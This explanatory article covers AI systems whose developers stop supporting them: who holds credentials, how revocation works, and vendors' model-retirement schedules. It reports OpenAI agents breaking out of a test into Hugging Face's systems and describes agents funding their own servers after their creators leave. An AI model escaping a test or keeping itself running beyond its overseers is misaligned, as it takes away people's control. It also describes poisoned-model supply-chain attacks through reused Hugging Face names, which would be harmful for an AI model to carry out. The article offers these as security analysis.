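# AI systems whose developers have withdrawn support: whether they may keep running, and who holds the credentials

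## What does it mean for a developer to withdraw support from an AI system?

A developer supports an artificial intelligence (AI) system by paying for the computers it runs on, fixing its faults, watching for misuse and responding to reported problems. The developer withdraws support when it stops doing some or all of this work. The system may keep running anyway. A downloaded model can produce text on a stranger's computer for years, and an automated assistant inside a company can keep reading files and sending messages long after the employee who set it up has changed jobs. An AI system is orphaned when it can still run but nobody responsible for it maintains it.

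### Models, products and agents

A model is the part of an AI system that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets the values of its parameters, and the file that stores these values is called the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's help.

A model does very little on its own. The European Commission explains in its Q&A on the EU's AI Act that a model becomes a system only with further components, such as a user interface. A product supplies these components, which can include an app or web page, user accounts, billing, stored conversations, and often filters on what the model may answer. The company that sells the product need not have made the model, and many products send each question to a model on another company's servers. A product can therefore lose its model even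 when its seller is doing well. The model can also remain available after every product that uses it has closed.

An agent is a model connected to tools and accounts so it can act as well as answer. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual sequence. The agent takes in instructions, fetches any further information they call for, processes the results, may take some action, and returns a response. It can fetch information and tools for the model several times before it finishes. An agent chasing an unpaid invoice, for instance, might look up the customer in a sales database, read the last few emails and send a reminder. Each of these steps requires access, which often remains in place after the task ends. EU law has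 no separate category for agents. In the European Commission's view, an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, so the rules for both apply to it.

The developer is the person or organisation that made and maintained the model, product or agent. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system for its own purposes. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, makes roughly the same distinction, and under its definitions a firm that builds a model and deploys it in-house is both developer and operator. The AI Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, use different terms. A "deployer" is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, unless the use is private. "Operator" covers everyone in the chain, including importers and distributors. The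 Act usually calls the developer the "provider", but a company that pays others to develop a system and sells it under its own name is also a provider.

### The parts of support

Support consists of five kinds of work. Hosting means running the system on computers the developer owns or rents, so others can reach it over a network. Updates change what the system does or keep it compatible with the software around it. Security fixes close flaws that an attacker could use. Monitoring means watching records of the system's activity for faults and misuse. Answering reports means reading and acting on what users and security researchers send in.

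The ETSI standard divides support duties between developers and operators. Developers must supply security updates and patches "where possible" and notify operators, who pass them on to end-users. Operators must log what the system and its users do, and both parties must publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. An operator whose developer has gone therefore still has its own duties, but no new patches to pass on. The standard requires developers to have contingency plans for when they cannot provide updates. Its end-of-life clause has only two provisions, one on transferring a model or its training data and one on decommissioning. Both apply when a developer or operator decides to take that step, and a developer that simply disappears makes no such decision.

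The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of products with digital elements, has a narrower notion of support. As quoted on the reference page *Support period*, the term covers only the time during which a manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities. This lasts at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. A manufacturer could meet that duty without otherwise improving the product.

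A developer can end one part of support and continue the others. *Model deprecations*, the page where Anthropic announces end dates for its Claude models, defines four stages. An active model has full support. A legacy model gets no more updates but still runs. A deprecated model also still runs, but Anthropic advises against using it, names a replacement and sets a retirement date, with at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Once a model is retired, Anthropic no longer serves it to the public, and requests to it fail. Newer Claude models reject certain settings that older ones accepted, so moving to the replacement takes some work, and an application without a maintainer has nobody to do it.

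Hosting may end on different dates on different platforms. Anthropic's dates apply to the platforms it operates, while some cloud companies that offer its models set their own. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* says that only Amazon's dates apply on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting access to models, and that a model stays there for at least 12 months after its launch on the service. The weights can outlast the hosting. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so it could put a retired Claude model back into service.

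Monitoring can lapse without any announcement. In Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026), a network administrator at a mid-sized company describes a major outage that took a long time to trace. An agent had been using an expired credential, and the company kept almost no records of what its non-human accounts did. This is one anonymous respondent's description from a survey by 1Password, which sells credential-management software, but the failure is an ordinary one. A developer can also stop answering reports without announcing it. If it keeps a model online but leaves the mailbox unread, a researcher who finds a flaw has nobody to tell.

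### Five situations

A laboratory may retire a model it hosts. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives the cost and complexity of providing public access as the reason. Anthropic has historically deprecated most of its models about a year after release. Outside users lose access to the model, but a laboratory that has kept the weights can run it again.

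A developer can withdraw support from a model whose weights it has released for anyone to download by no longer correcting them or answering questions about them. Every copy still works as it did before, with the same flaws, on machines the developer does not control.

Sometimes the company behind a product closes. Its hosted service ends when nobody pays for the servers, but the apps on customers' devices and the permissions customers gave the product may remain. The weights, customer data and keys pass to whoever buys or winds up the business, if anyone takes charge of them.

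Inside organisations, an agent usually loses support when the employee who built it leaves. The company and its IT department remain, but without the person who knew what the agent was for. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation* describes agents that inherit their creator's permissions within an online service and stay active after that person has moved to another position.

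Finally, an agent may pay its own bills after its creator has gone. The creator leaves it money, such as cryptocurrency, and the private key needed to spend it, and the agent uses them to rent a server and buy access to a model. It can then run until the money runs out or a supplier refuses to serve it.

An orphaned agent has no owner, whereas a dormant agent is still enabled but has not run for a stated period. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports on a security firm's analysis that measured inactivity from the last recorded run, and adds that some agents run only once a month or once a quarter. An agent's run history therefore does not show whether it has an attentive owner, since even an orphaned agent may run every night.

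### Credentials

A credential is a secret or token that proves a right of access, and much of the practical power over an AI system lies with whoever holds its credentials. Specialists use the word more narrowly. In NIST's *Glossary* for digital identity, a credential is the record that ties an identity to an authenticator, and the authenticator is the thing that the user actually holds and controls. A definition of "authenticator" that NIST lists elsewhere has a password and a token as its examples and covers processes and devices as well as people. Everyday usage, which the trade press follows, calls all of these things credentials. The main kinds are:

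- A password is a secret that a person or program enters to log in to an account.
- An API key is a fixed string of characters that a program sends with its requests to another service (an API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which programs communicate).
- An access token is a string that a service issues once it has approved a login or a request, often for a limited time and purpose.
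- A service account is an account that belongs to a program and not to a person; strictly it is the thing that a key or token opens.
- A private key is the secret half of a pair of related keys, whose public half anyone may have.
- A signing key is a private key that its holder uses to sign software or messages, so that others can check with the public key where they came from.

Several of these work for whoever possesses them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agents and identity, points out that a static API key does not prove who is using it, because any person or program with access to the key can call the service. Someone can therefore have custody of a credential or of the weights, meaning actual possession, without having the legal right to them. A firm may own an account whose password only a former employee knows. The former employee may also still have a working token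 that he has no right to use.

Revocation means cancelling a credential before it expires. Deprovisioning permanently removes an agent's identity and all its access rights. Switching an agent off doesn't automatically do either. IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* treats cancelling keys at outside services as a separate step. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* (2026), an opinion piece, describes a harder case, in which the agent shares a token with two other automations. Nobody can tell which permissions belong to the agent and which to the programs still running, and cancelling the token may break all three.

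### Three questions that need separate answers

When a developer withdraws support from an AI system, people tend to treat at least three separate questions as one: whether anyone can stop the system, who is responsible for it, and whether it should run.

Whether the system can be stopped is a factual question about custody and how the system works, and the answer can be "partly". Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026), which reports on a survey by the security firm Delinea, mentions organisations that can revoke an agent's credentials immediately but need more time to end its open session. The AI Act makes a related distinction between "withdrawal", which means preventing a system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market, and "recall", which means getting it back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it.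 Withdrawal in this sense does not stop the copies already in use.

Responsibility depends on the law and on how an organisation divides its work, and it can be clear on paper but missing in practice. The 1Password survey asked 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms who is accountable when an agent causes harm. Help Net Security reports that the answers were spread across many roles, and that 65% of respondents thought the responsibility should lie with a different person. Another 5% named the agent itself. SC Media's commentary *The hidden identity challenge of agentic AI* rejects that idea on the ground that nobody can hold an agent accountable for its decisions. It recommends that every agent have its own identity and a human owner, so that investigators can trace its actions to a person.

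Whether the system should run depends on what it does for people and what it puts at risk. Being able to stop it is not enough reason to do so, because stopping has drawbacks too. Anthropic lists several for its own models: users have to switch to something else, researchers lose access to a model they were studying, and retirement brings risks related to safety and the models' welfare. These drawbacks have to be weighed against the risks of running a system with unfixed flaws and unmonitored access.

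A slightly extended example from Help Net Security shows how the answers can differ. An agent keeps customer records up to date, and every Monday another program uses those records to prepare renewal quotes. Suppose the employee who built the agent has left. The IT department can stop it immediately. The company is the obvious party to hold responsible for it, although no employee is assigned to look after it. The agent needs a new owner, but it should probably keep running for now, because without it the company would soon send out quotes based on outdated records. If the agent instead ran on a server it rented with its own money, the company could block its access to the customer database but could not switch it off. Blocking its access would still lead to incorrect quotes.

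## Which credentials keep an AI system running, and who holds them?

Blocking an agent's access to a database and switching off the server it runs on take different credentials, often held by different people. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) divides a single action among several parties: a user asks for the task, the agent chooses the step, the program around the agent holds the credentials, and an outside service receives the request. In this scheme, the operator supplies the credentials. But an operator that buys a finished product often leaves this to the vendor, and may not learn how few credentials it holds until the vendor closes.

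### The layers of a running system

A typical product rents its servers from a cloud company and its model from a laboratory. Its credentials, and the powers that come with them, usually fall to these parties:

| Layer | Usual holder during support | Usual holder afterwards | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The laboratory, for a hosted model; anyone with a copy, for a downloadable one | The same parties, or whoever buys the laboratory's assets | Start, stop, change and watch the copies on its own machines, but no others |
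| Cloud account | The product's developer | A liquidator or buyer by right; often a former employee in practice | Start, stop and change the program, and read its logs. The cloud company can also stop it |
| Model API key | The developer, sometimes the operator | Anyone with a copy, until the laboratory or the account's owner cancels it | Send requests to the model at the account owner's expense. Cancelling the key takes access to the account |
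| Access tokens for outside tools | The program, once a user has approved them | The program, until the user, the operator or the outside service cancels them | Read or act inside the tool. Cancelling a token ends that access and leaves the agent running |
| Update-signing key | The developer's engineers | A buyer, a liquidator, a former engineer or nobody | Change or disable every installed copy that takes signed updates |
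| Repository and domain names | The developer | Whoever registers them next | Change what people find or download under the name, and receive its email |
| Logs | The developer, on the cloud company's storage | Anyone who can open the cloud account, until the cloud company deletes them | Watch |
| Payment method | The developer or the user | Nobody, once the bank closes the account | Pay, and stop the system slowly by not paying |

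The cloud account gives the most control over whether the system keeps running. The program must store its other credentials where it can use them, so a person who gets into the cloud account can usually find the model API key and the tool tokens there too. An unfixed flaw in the program may give a stranger much the same control without a password. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports a scan of 972,546 public AI apps on three hosting platforms, Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope. About one in seven of the apps (139,475) ran outdated software components with known flaws of this sort.

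An agent gets an access token for an outside tool when a person logs in to the service, reviews the permissions the agent requests and approves them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes this as the main way for consumers to give an agent access to their email or bank. Many agents reach their tools through an intermediate server that follows the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. That server has to log in to the final tool separately, which the paper notes is often done by custom means. Cancelling the agent's access to the intermediate server may therefore leave the server's own credential for the tool working.

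The update-signing key matters most for software on customers' own devices, where an installed app rejects any update not signed with it. Someone with the key and a way to deliver an update can change every copy at once. If a closing company destroys the key, nobody can update the installed copies, including a successor who wants to send a security fix.

Who pays to run an app depends on the platform. According to Gu and colleagues, ModelScope charges the developer, Replicate charges the user, and Hugging Face charges the developer unless the app asks users to pay. An app that bills its users can keep running after its developer's bank account closes.

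Even someone who can only read an app's logs may find a working credential there, such as an API key, and use it. Some of the platforms let any user read the logs of a running app. Gu and colleagues flagged 936 apps whose logs potentially exposed secrets even though the developers had followed the official instructions for storing them. The team checked a sample by hand and found that many of the leaks were real.

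### An invented example: a clinic's appointment agent

The following case is invented, and its day counts are assumptions, because suppliers set their own grace periods for unpaid bills.

A small vendor sells a clinic an agent that books appointments. The clinic's website links to a page at the vendor's web address, where patients write to the agent. The vendor's program runs in the vendor's cloud account and uses the vendor's API key to send each message to a laboratory's hosted model. The clinic's office manager used her own work account to give the agent access to the calendar, so that it could see and fill free slots. The vendor pays the laboratory and the cloud company with the same company card. The vendor keeps the agent's logs in its cloud account, and the calendar keeps its own history of changes.

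| Day | Credentials that still work | Who could stop the agent | Who could see its logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: the vendor stops trading and dismisses its staff | All | A former engineer who knows the cloud password; the cloud company; the laboratory, by refusing the key. The clinic could only end the bookings | The former engineer |
| 5: a court appoints a liquidator | All | The same parties, and the liquidator after proving the appointment to the cloud company | The former engineer, and the liquidator on request |
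| 14: the office manager leaves and the clinic closes her account | All except the calendar token | The same parties as on day 5 | The same people as on day 5 |
| 30: the card fails and the laboratory suspends the API key | Cloud account, domain name | The agent can no longer answer; the engineer, liquidator or cloud company could take down its page | The same people as on day 5 |
| 60: the cloud company suspends the account | Domain name | Everything has stopped | Nobody, unless the liquidator pays the bill |
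| 90: the cloud company deletes the stored data | Domain name | Everything has stopped | Nobody |
| 300: the domain registration lapses and a stranger buys the name | Domain name, now the stranger's | Only the stranger, or the stranger's suppliers, can take down a new page at the old address | Nobody |

On day 0 the clinic can cancel the calendar token and take the link off its website, and it should probably do both. Patients who saved the page can still write to the agent, though, and it will still reply. The laboratory could stop the replies completely, but it sees only a paying customer's key and may not know that a clinic depends on them.

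The agent fails in stages, which does patients more harm than a complete stop on day 0 would have done. From day 14 it talks to patients without access to the calendar. Depending on how the vendor wrote the program, it may apologise or offer slots that are already full. From day 30 no model processes the messages, yet the page can go on sending its automatic "we have received your request" for another month, even though the clinic never sees those requests.

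The logs disappear because the liquidator, who works for the creditors, has little reason to pay the small cloud bill that would have saved them. If a patient complains on day 100 about what the agent told her in the first week, the calendar's history will show whether there was a booking, but nothing about the conversation.

According to IT Brew's *What can IT pros do if an AI vendor disappears?*, the Los Angeles school district introduced a chatbot called "Ed" for students and parents in March 2024. By July, its vendor, AllHere Education, had furloughed most of its staff, and the chatbot was off.

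### How custody and legal right come apart

On day 5 of the clinic example, the liquidator has a right to the cloud account but lacks the password, which the engineer holds without any right to the account. Three everyday practices separate the right to an account from its password in this way.

Suppose the vendor gave the agent's calendar token to a second program, which texts reminders to patients. The clinic is entitled to end the agent's access and keep the reminders, but cancelling the token would end both. *VERA* (2026), a proposal for cancelling permissions among agents that work across several organisations, treats each permission as a link from one party to another and cancels links instead of whole credentials. A program stays active while at least one unbroken chain of links connects it to someone entitled to authorise it. If the office manager and the clinic's owner have each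 authorised the reminder program, it should survive the loss of either permission. It should stop if both are cancelled at once, even though neither cancellation alone would stop it, so *VERA* requires a system to work out simultaneous cancellations jointly. The shared token cannot support this because it does not record who authorised which program.

Agents also commonly borrow an employee's access. South observes that an agent's actions often can't be distinguished from those of the user whose access it has. In the example, the calendar's history would list every booking under the office manager's name, including those the agent made while she was on holiday. The agent could make bookings only while she was employed at the clinic, even though the clinic's own right to make them didn't depend on her employment. South recommends that agents have their own identity and act explicitly on somebody's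 behalf, so the service can tell agent and user apart. People who have no right to the employee's access can also use it through the agent. Surapani and colleagues call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which an intermediary uses its own authority to carry out a request that the requester could not have made directly. For example, a receptionist might ask the agent what is in the manager's private calendar, and the agent could use the manager's access to answer.

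Finally, an account can outlast the company that opened it. The cloud company's contract was with the vendor, so it may well refuse to give the clinic the logs, even if they are mostly about the clinic's patients. Once the vendor is gone, there may be nobody left who can give permission, although the former engineer's password still works.

Old credentials can keep working even after an orderly change of owner. Gu and colleagues found that Hugging Face did not cancel the tokens for opening an app when the app changed hands, so someone with a token from before the transfer could still get in. The researchers reported this and their other findings to the platforms.

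Cancelling a credential and ending an agent's legal authority are also separate acts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal framework for agents, uses "revocation" only for the second, as when a person dismisses a human representative. Under that framework, the document that ends the authority determines the legal standing of anything the agent did before or tries to do afterwards, regardless of which technical measure stopped it. The clinic could write to the vendor on day 0 to say that the agent no longer acts for it. The letter might matter in a later dispute about a booking, but it would not stop the agent from making bookings.

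### Names as credentials

Although anyone can read a domain name, it works as a credential because many services give access to whoever controls it. That person can receive all email sent to addresses under the domain, and most online accounts use email to check who their owner is.

Truffle Security's *Millions at Risk Due to Google's OAuth Flaw* describes how a researcher bought a failed startup's old domain name and re-created its employees' email addresses. Using Google's login button with those addresses, he got into old employee accounts at ChatGPT, Slack, Notion and Zoom, and at HR systems that contained social security numbers. Google first responded that the login was "working as intended". SecurityWeek's *Google OAuth Flaw Leads to Account Takeover When Domain Ownership Changes* points out that he could not read the old emails, because a re-created address does not give access to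 the data Google stored for the previous one.

The researcher, Ayrey, made a rough estimate of the scale, which SC Media reports. He took a list of 116,000 failed startups and assumed that half had used Google's workplace service, with ten employees each and ten outside accounts per employee, which gives 5.8 million accounts. Every factor after the first is a guess, and the outside services logged him into an existing account only some of the time, so the figure suggests that the problem is large but doesn't reliably measure it. With AI products, a stranger can end up inside the tools an agent used, and perhaps inside the account that controls the agent, without stealing anything.

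On Hugging Face, a model's name consists of its author's account name and a title, and programs fetch models by that name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a study from the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, found that when an author deleted their account, Hugging Face made the account name available again. A stranger could then register it and publish a different model under the old title, and any program that still requested the original model by name would get the stranger's version.

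Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two commercial platforms that offer Hugging Face models to their customers. Google's Vertex AI still listed several models as verified and ready to use, although the accounts that had published them no longer existed. They registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing code that would give them remote access to the machine that loaded it. When they had Vertex AI deploy the model, they gained access to an isolated part of Google's cloud with limited reach. The same test on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry gave them the permissions of the machine running the model, and so a first foothold in a customer's environment. They removed the harmful code after each test.

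Kaggle, a data-science site that Google owns, also offered several models with the same weakness, and a search of public code found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names a stranger could register. Saraf and Balassiano's own tests showed that a takeover was possible. They report no attack by anyone else, and their tests do not show how often takeovers have happened.

If a model's author deletes their Hugging Face account, requests for the model fail until someone re-registers the name, so users are more likely to notice. A change is harder to notice when the model has moved to a new owner, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one and users have no reason to update their code. If the old account is later deleted and a stranger takes its name, the redirect ends and users get the stranger's model instead. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace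 reuse poses AI supply chain risk* notes that this may draw less suspicion because users see no interruption. A company that sells its models and deletes its old account can therefore leave its users worse off than one that abandons the account without deleting it.

After hearing from Saraf and Balassiano in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose authors have gone and marking them as unverified, which prevents customers from deploying them on Vertex AI. The researchers also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but in their September 2025 article they mention no change by either company and say the risk remains. They advise users to tie their code to one exact version of a model, or to keep a checked copy in storage the users control. Both measures reduce reliance on the model's name, and a user with a copy also no longer depends on the author's account staying open.

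### Many who can stop it, none who can take it over unseen

In the clinic example, one engineer's password was enough to stop the agent, change it and read everything it had written. It would be safer to separate these powers. Any one of several parties could stop the system, but restarting or changing it would require more than one of them and leave a record that all of them could see.

Each supplier can already refuse its own service. In July 2026, as Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop*, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could protect itself without OpenAI's credentials, but it could not have switched the agents off. Perez points out that stopping an agent in one place may leave its activity running elsewhere,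 and proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop at every site where someone could halt an agent.

Revoking a permission also takes time to reach every service. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) describes two stages. First, the issuer stops granting anything new under the permission. Then each outside service puts up its own barrier, and until it does, an action that was already authorised may still get through. No one can certify that the permission has no further effect until every service has its barrier in place and has accounted for what arrived earlier. If the clinic withdrew its permission at nine o'clock, a messaging service that had not yet processed the change could still text a patient at five past.

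If any *k* of *n* parties can together change the system, a hostile takeover needs *k* dishonest parties, and the system becomes impossible to change once *n* − *k* + 1 parties have disappeared. With three parties, one bankruptcy blocks every future fix if all must agree, whereas one dishonest party is enough for a takeover if any of them can act alone. If any two can act together, a takeover needs two dishonest parties, and changes remain possible until two parties have disappeared. The clinic, the vendor and an outside custodian could share the update-signing key and control of the cloud account under this two-of-three rule. If the vendor closed, the other two could still repair the agent, move it to a new supplier or shut it down for good.

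The clinic should also approve calendar access from its own account, not an employee's. It should have its own API key with the laboratory, which would give it a real way to stop the system on day 0 and keep the vendor's unpaid bill from cutting off the model on day 30. A copy of the logs should go to storage where the vendor can add entries but not delete them, and someone should pay for the domain name several years ahead. These measures would not make a secret takeover impossible. Two of the three parties could conspire, though the third would receive notice of the change. The cloud company also has physical control of the server and could in principle alter the program without asking anyone.

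The main drawback is that more people can stop the system by mistake. Financial Express' *Claude ‘takes down’ fintech startup as Anthropic suspends over 60 accounts* reports that Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at the fintech startup Belo after automated systems flagged them. Belo's staff lost their conversation histories and the connections to their other tools for more than 15 hours. Belo's chief technology officer called the suspension a false positive. A clinic that lost its system for 15 hours would miss a day of bookings. If three parties can each make such a mistake, the risk is roughly three times as high.

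Stopping a system can also affect more users than anyone intended. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez explains that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when a vendor uses a single API key for all its clinics, because the laboratory cannot stop one clinic's agent without stopping the others. Giving each customer a separate key would solve this, but there would be more keys to manage.

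Giving many people the power to stop something does not ensure that any of them will use it. Perez describes a February 2026 accident at a station near Boston in which a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator. People passed him for more than twenty minutes and nobody pressed the stop button, though anyone could have. He died ten days later. Perez also used two language models to code 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI, and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. The incidents involving agents mostly lacked the technical means to stop, which the shared arrangement would supply. It would not settle whether the clinic, the custodian or the laboratory should act first, so their contract has to specify who does and how the others will know if that party has failed to act.

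The custodian will also want a fee, and a second copy of the logs creates another place from which patients' messages can leak. An urgent security fix has to wait for two approvals, which could leave the flaw open over a weekend. A small clinic could reasonably decide that this is too much for an appointment agent and keep only the cheapest measures: its own API key, calendar access from a clinic account, and a receptionist who knows how to cancel both.

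## Can a developer switch off a model it no longer supports?

A developer can switch off a copy of a model that runs on computers it controls, such as its own servers. It has less control over a copy that a cloud company runs, and it may have none over a copy inside a customer's network or on the computer of someone who downloaded the weights. The same model can be in several of these places at once, so it may keep running elsewhere after its developer retires it.

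### Models on the laboratory's own servers

An application that uses a hosted model sends each request to the laboratory's servers with the model's name. The laboratory can retire the model by no longer accepting requests for that name, and it doesn't need the customer's consent or credentials to do so. Anthropic's servers return error 404 ("not found") when an application requests a retired model. The application keeps running and keeps its access to email, calendars and databases. Depending on how its programmer handled errors, it may crash, repeat the failed request indefinitely or switch to another model.

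Anthropic classes its models as active, legacy, deprecated or retired, and only retirement switches a model off. Its policy sets a minimum of 60 days' notice, but the actual notice has varied. Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude Opus 3 on June 30, 2025 and carried it out 189 days later, on January 5, 2026. It announced the retirement of Claude Opus 4.5 on November 23, 2026 and set the date at January 22, 2027, 60 days later. Every retirement date it has announced since December 2025 came with 60 to 62 days' notice, while its earlier notices ranged from 63 to 189 days. Anthropic also lists a date for each active model before which it does not expect to retire it, usually about a year after release, so customers can plan somewhat further ahead than the notice periods suggest.

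OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, and at least three months for specialised variants, such as versions made for programming. It may withdraw a preview model, meaning one released for early testing, with as little as two weeks' notice. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. After the shutdown date, some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model that is no longer available to the public.

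OpenAI gave GPT-5 customers the full six months' notice, from June 11 to December 11, 2026. But on October 14, 2026, it announced that versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down three months later, on January 14, 2027. A developer on the OpenAI community forum complained that this came "without required notice". The complaint looks fair if these were generally available models, unless OpenAI was relying on its exception for safety and compliance. A published notice period helps customers plan, but the company that wrote the policy can depart from it.

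Google's *Gemini deprecations* uses the word "deprecation" for an announcement that Google no longer supports a model and will soon shut it down. Google lists the earliest possible shutdown date and promises to tell users the exact date in advance, but doesn't commit to a number of days' notice. As of June 2026, the earliest date for Gemini 2.5 Pro was October 16, 2026, 16 months after its release. Google can shut down preview models much sooner, as it did with Gemini 3 Pro Preview less than four months after its release.

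Microsoft sells access to models from OpenAI and other developers through its Foundry service. It sets the retirement date for most generally available models at launch, 18 months ahead. It closes these models to new customers after 12 months and notifies existing customers at least 60 days before retirement. Microsoft grants no extensions and may retire a model early if it finds a security or compliance problem.

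On many Foundry deployments, Microsoft automatically replaces a retired model with a newer one. When it retired two versions of GPT-4o on March 31, 2026, it moved standard deployments to GPT-5.1. Customers can turn off automatic upgrades, but their deployment then stops working on the retirement date. Automatic upgrades keep a well-maintained application running, but they are riskier for an orphaned agent. The agent keeps the same access to the company's records but runs on a different model, and nobody has tested the combination. If the deployment stopped working instead, the failed requests would give somebody a reason to look at the agent.

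Amazon Bedrock keeps models launched before September 7, 2026 available for at least 12 months and gives at least six months' notice before retiring them. The newer policy in AWS's *Model lifecycle* provides six months' notice for most models and 45 days for the others. Each model's information page lists its notice period.

| Company | Minimum notice in its policy | How long a model normally lasts | Exceptions |
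|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Usually at least a year | Continued access to Claude Opus 3 |
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 months for specialised variants; about 2 weeks for previews | No general minimum | Faster shutdown for safety or compliance; possible dedicated capacity afterwards |
| Google, for Gemini | Advance notice of unspecified length | Until the earliest date listed for the model, if there is one | None in the policy |
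| Microsoft | 60 days; 30 days for previews | 18 months, or less if the model's provider decides so | Emergency retirement; no extensions |
| AWS, for newer models on Bedrock | 6 months or 45 days | Until at least the date on the model's page, where there is one | Private arrangement with the model's provider |

These notices help only if someone reads them. Anthropic and OpenAI email customers who are using the model, and Microsoft emails the owner of the subscription. If the recipient has left the company, or the customer was a startup that has closed, the warning goes unread. OpenAI and Microsoft also publish retirement dates in a form that programs can read, so a company could have software check every model its agents use and alert a team instead of one employee. Anthropic lets customers export a record of which API key has used which model, which can help a company find an agent it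 had forgotten.

Once a model enters its notice period, Amazon may also cut off an existing customer's access to it after 15 days of inactivity. An agent that prepares a report once a month could therefore fail long before the official end date.

### Models on a partner's cloud

A developer may also let a cloud company run its model and sell access to it. The cloud company then holds the weights on its computers and controls which requests the model answers. Amazon Bedrock and one of Google Cloud's two Claude services work this way, and both have their own end dates. The table compares end dates from Anthropic, AWS and Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations*. Amazon's dates vary by region, so the table gives the latest one for each model.

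| Model | End on Anthropic's own platforms | End on Google Cloud | Last end date on Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 28, 2025 | February 19, 2026 | November 13, 2026 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 19, 2026 | May 11, 2026 | November 13, 2026 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | April 20, 2026 | August 23, 2026 | November 27, 2026 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than a year left on Amazon's service in parts of Asia when Anthropic stopped serving it. Some people could therefore still use the model after Anthropic's announcement in October 2025.

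A cloud partner can also stop serving a model before its developer does. Google Cloud gave customers 32 days' notice that it would stop serving Claude 3 Opus on August 1, 2025, while Anthropic continued to serve it until January 2026. A Google Cloud customer who relied on Anthropic's date would have lost the model five months earlier than expected.

Google Cloud offers Claude both as a service that Anthropic manages and as one that Google manages, so it isn't always obvious whose retirement dates apply. The Anthropic-managed service follows Anthropic's schedule. For the Google-managed service, Google sets the end dates and usage limits, bills customers and governs how their data is handled, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. Customers who want a record of their requests and the model's answers use Google's logging service, and Anthropic advises them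 to keep at least 30 days of logs to help investigate misuse. An investigator tracing what an agent did with Google-managed Claude would therefore start with the customer or Google.

The laboratory still has some influence over a model on a partner's cloud. According to AWS, the model's provider moves an older model on Bedrock into its notice period. For many older models, the provider sets higher prices for the last months of that period. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a personal blog post, gives the price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as $6 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $30 per million of output. A high price encourages customers to move, but an unattended application will keep running up charges until the payment card fails. The provider can also agree privately with a customer to continue access after the end date.

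If Anthropic found a serious flaw in an old model, it could immediately stop the model on its own platforms, but it would need Amazon to stop it on Bedrock. The contract between the two companies determines how quickly Amazon would have to act; the lifecycle policies that customers see do not.

A contract can also give the laboratory control of the dates. Amazon sells access to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on Bedrock, but OpenAI's notice periods and exceptions apply. On Microsoft's cloud, by contrast, Microsoft scheduled GPT-4.1 to end on October 14, 2026, three months before OpenAI's date. Versions of GPT-4.1 that customers have fine-tuned, meaning trained further on their own examples, can run there for another year, until October 2027. On its own service, OpenAI ends fine-tuned versions together with the original model, so customers who paid for fine-tuning can lose their versions nine months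 earlier than they would on Microsoft's cloud. With both companies, customers supplied the training examples but never held the resulting weights.

A public report that a model has been shut down can be true of only one service. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reported that OpenAI had shut down GPT-4o "for good", but OpenAI's schedule for software developers listed versions of it as available until January 2027.

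### Copies inside a customer's own systems

Some customers run a copy of a model on a network that the developer cannot access. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense was partly about how much control a developer keeps over such a copy.

Anthropic said in a statement that the Department widely used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post based on the later court opinion, gives the sequence of events. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Department's terms,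 and Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that the use of Claude in the Department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

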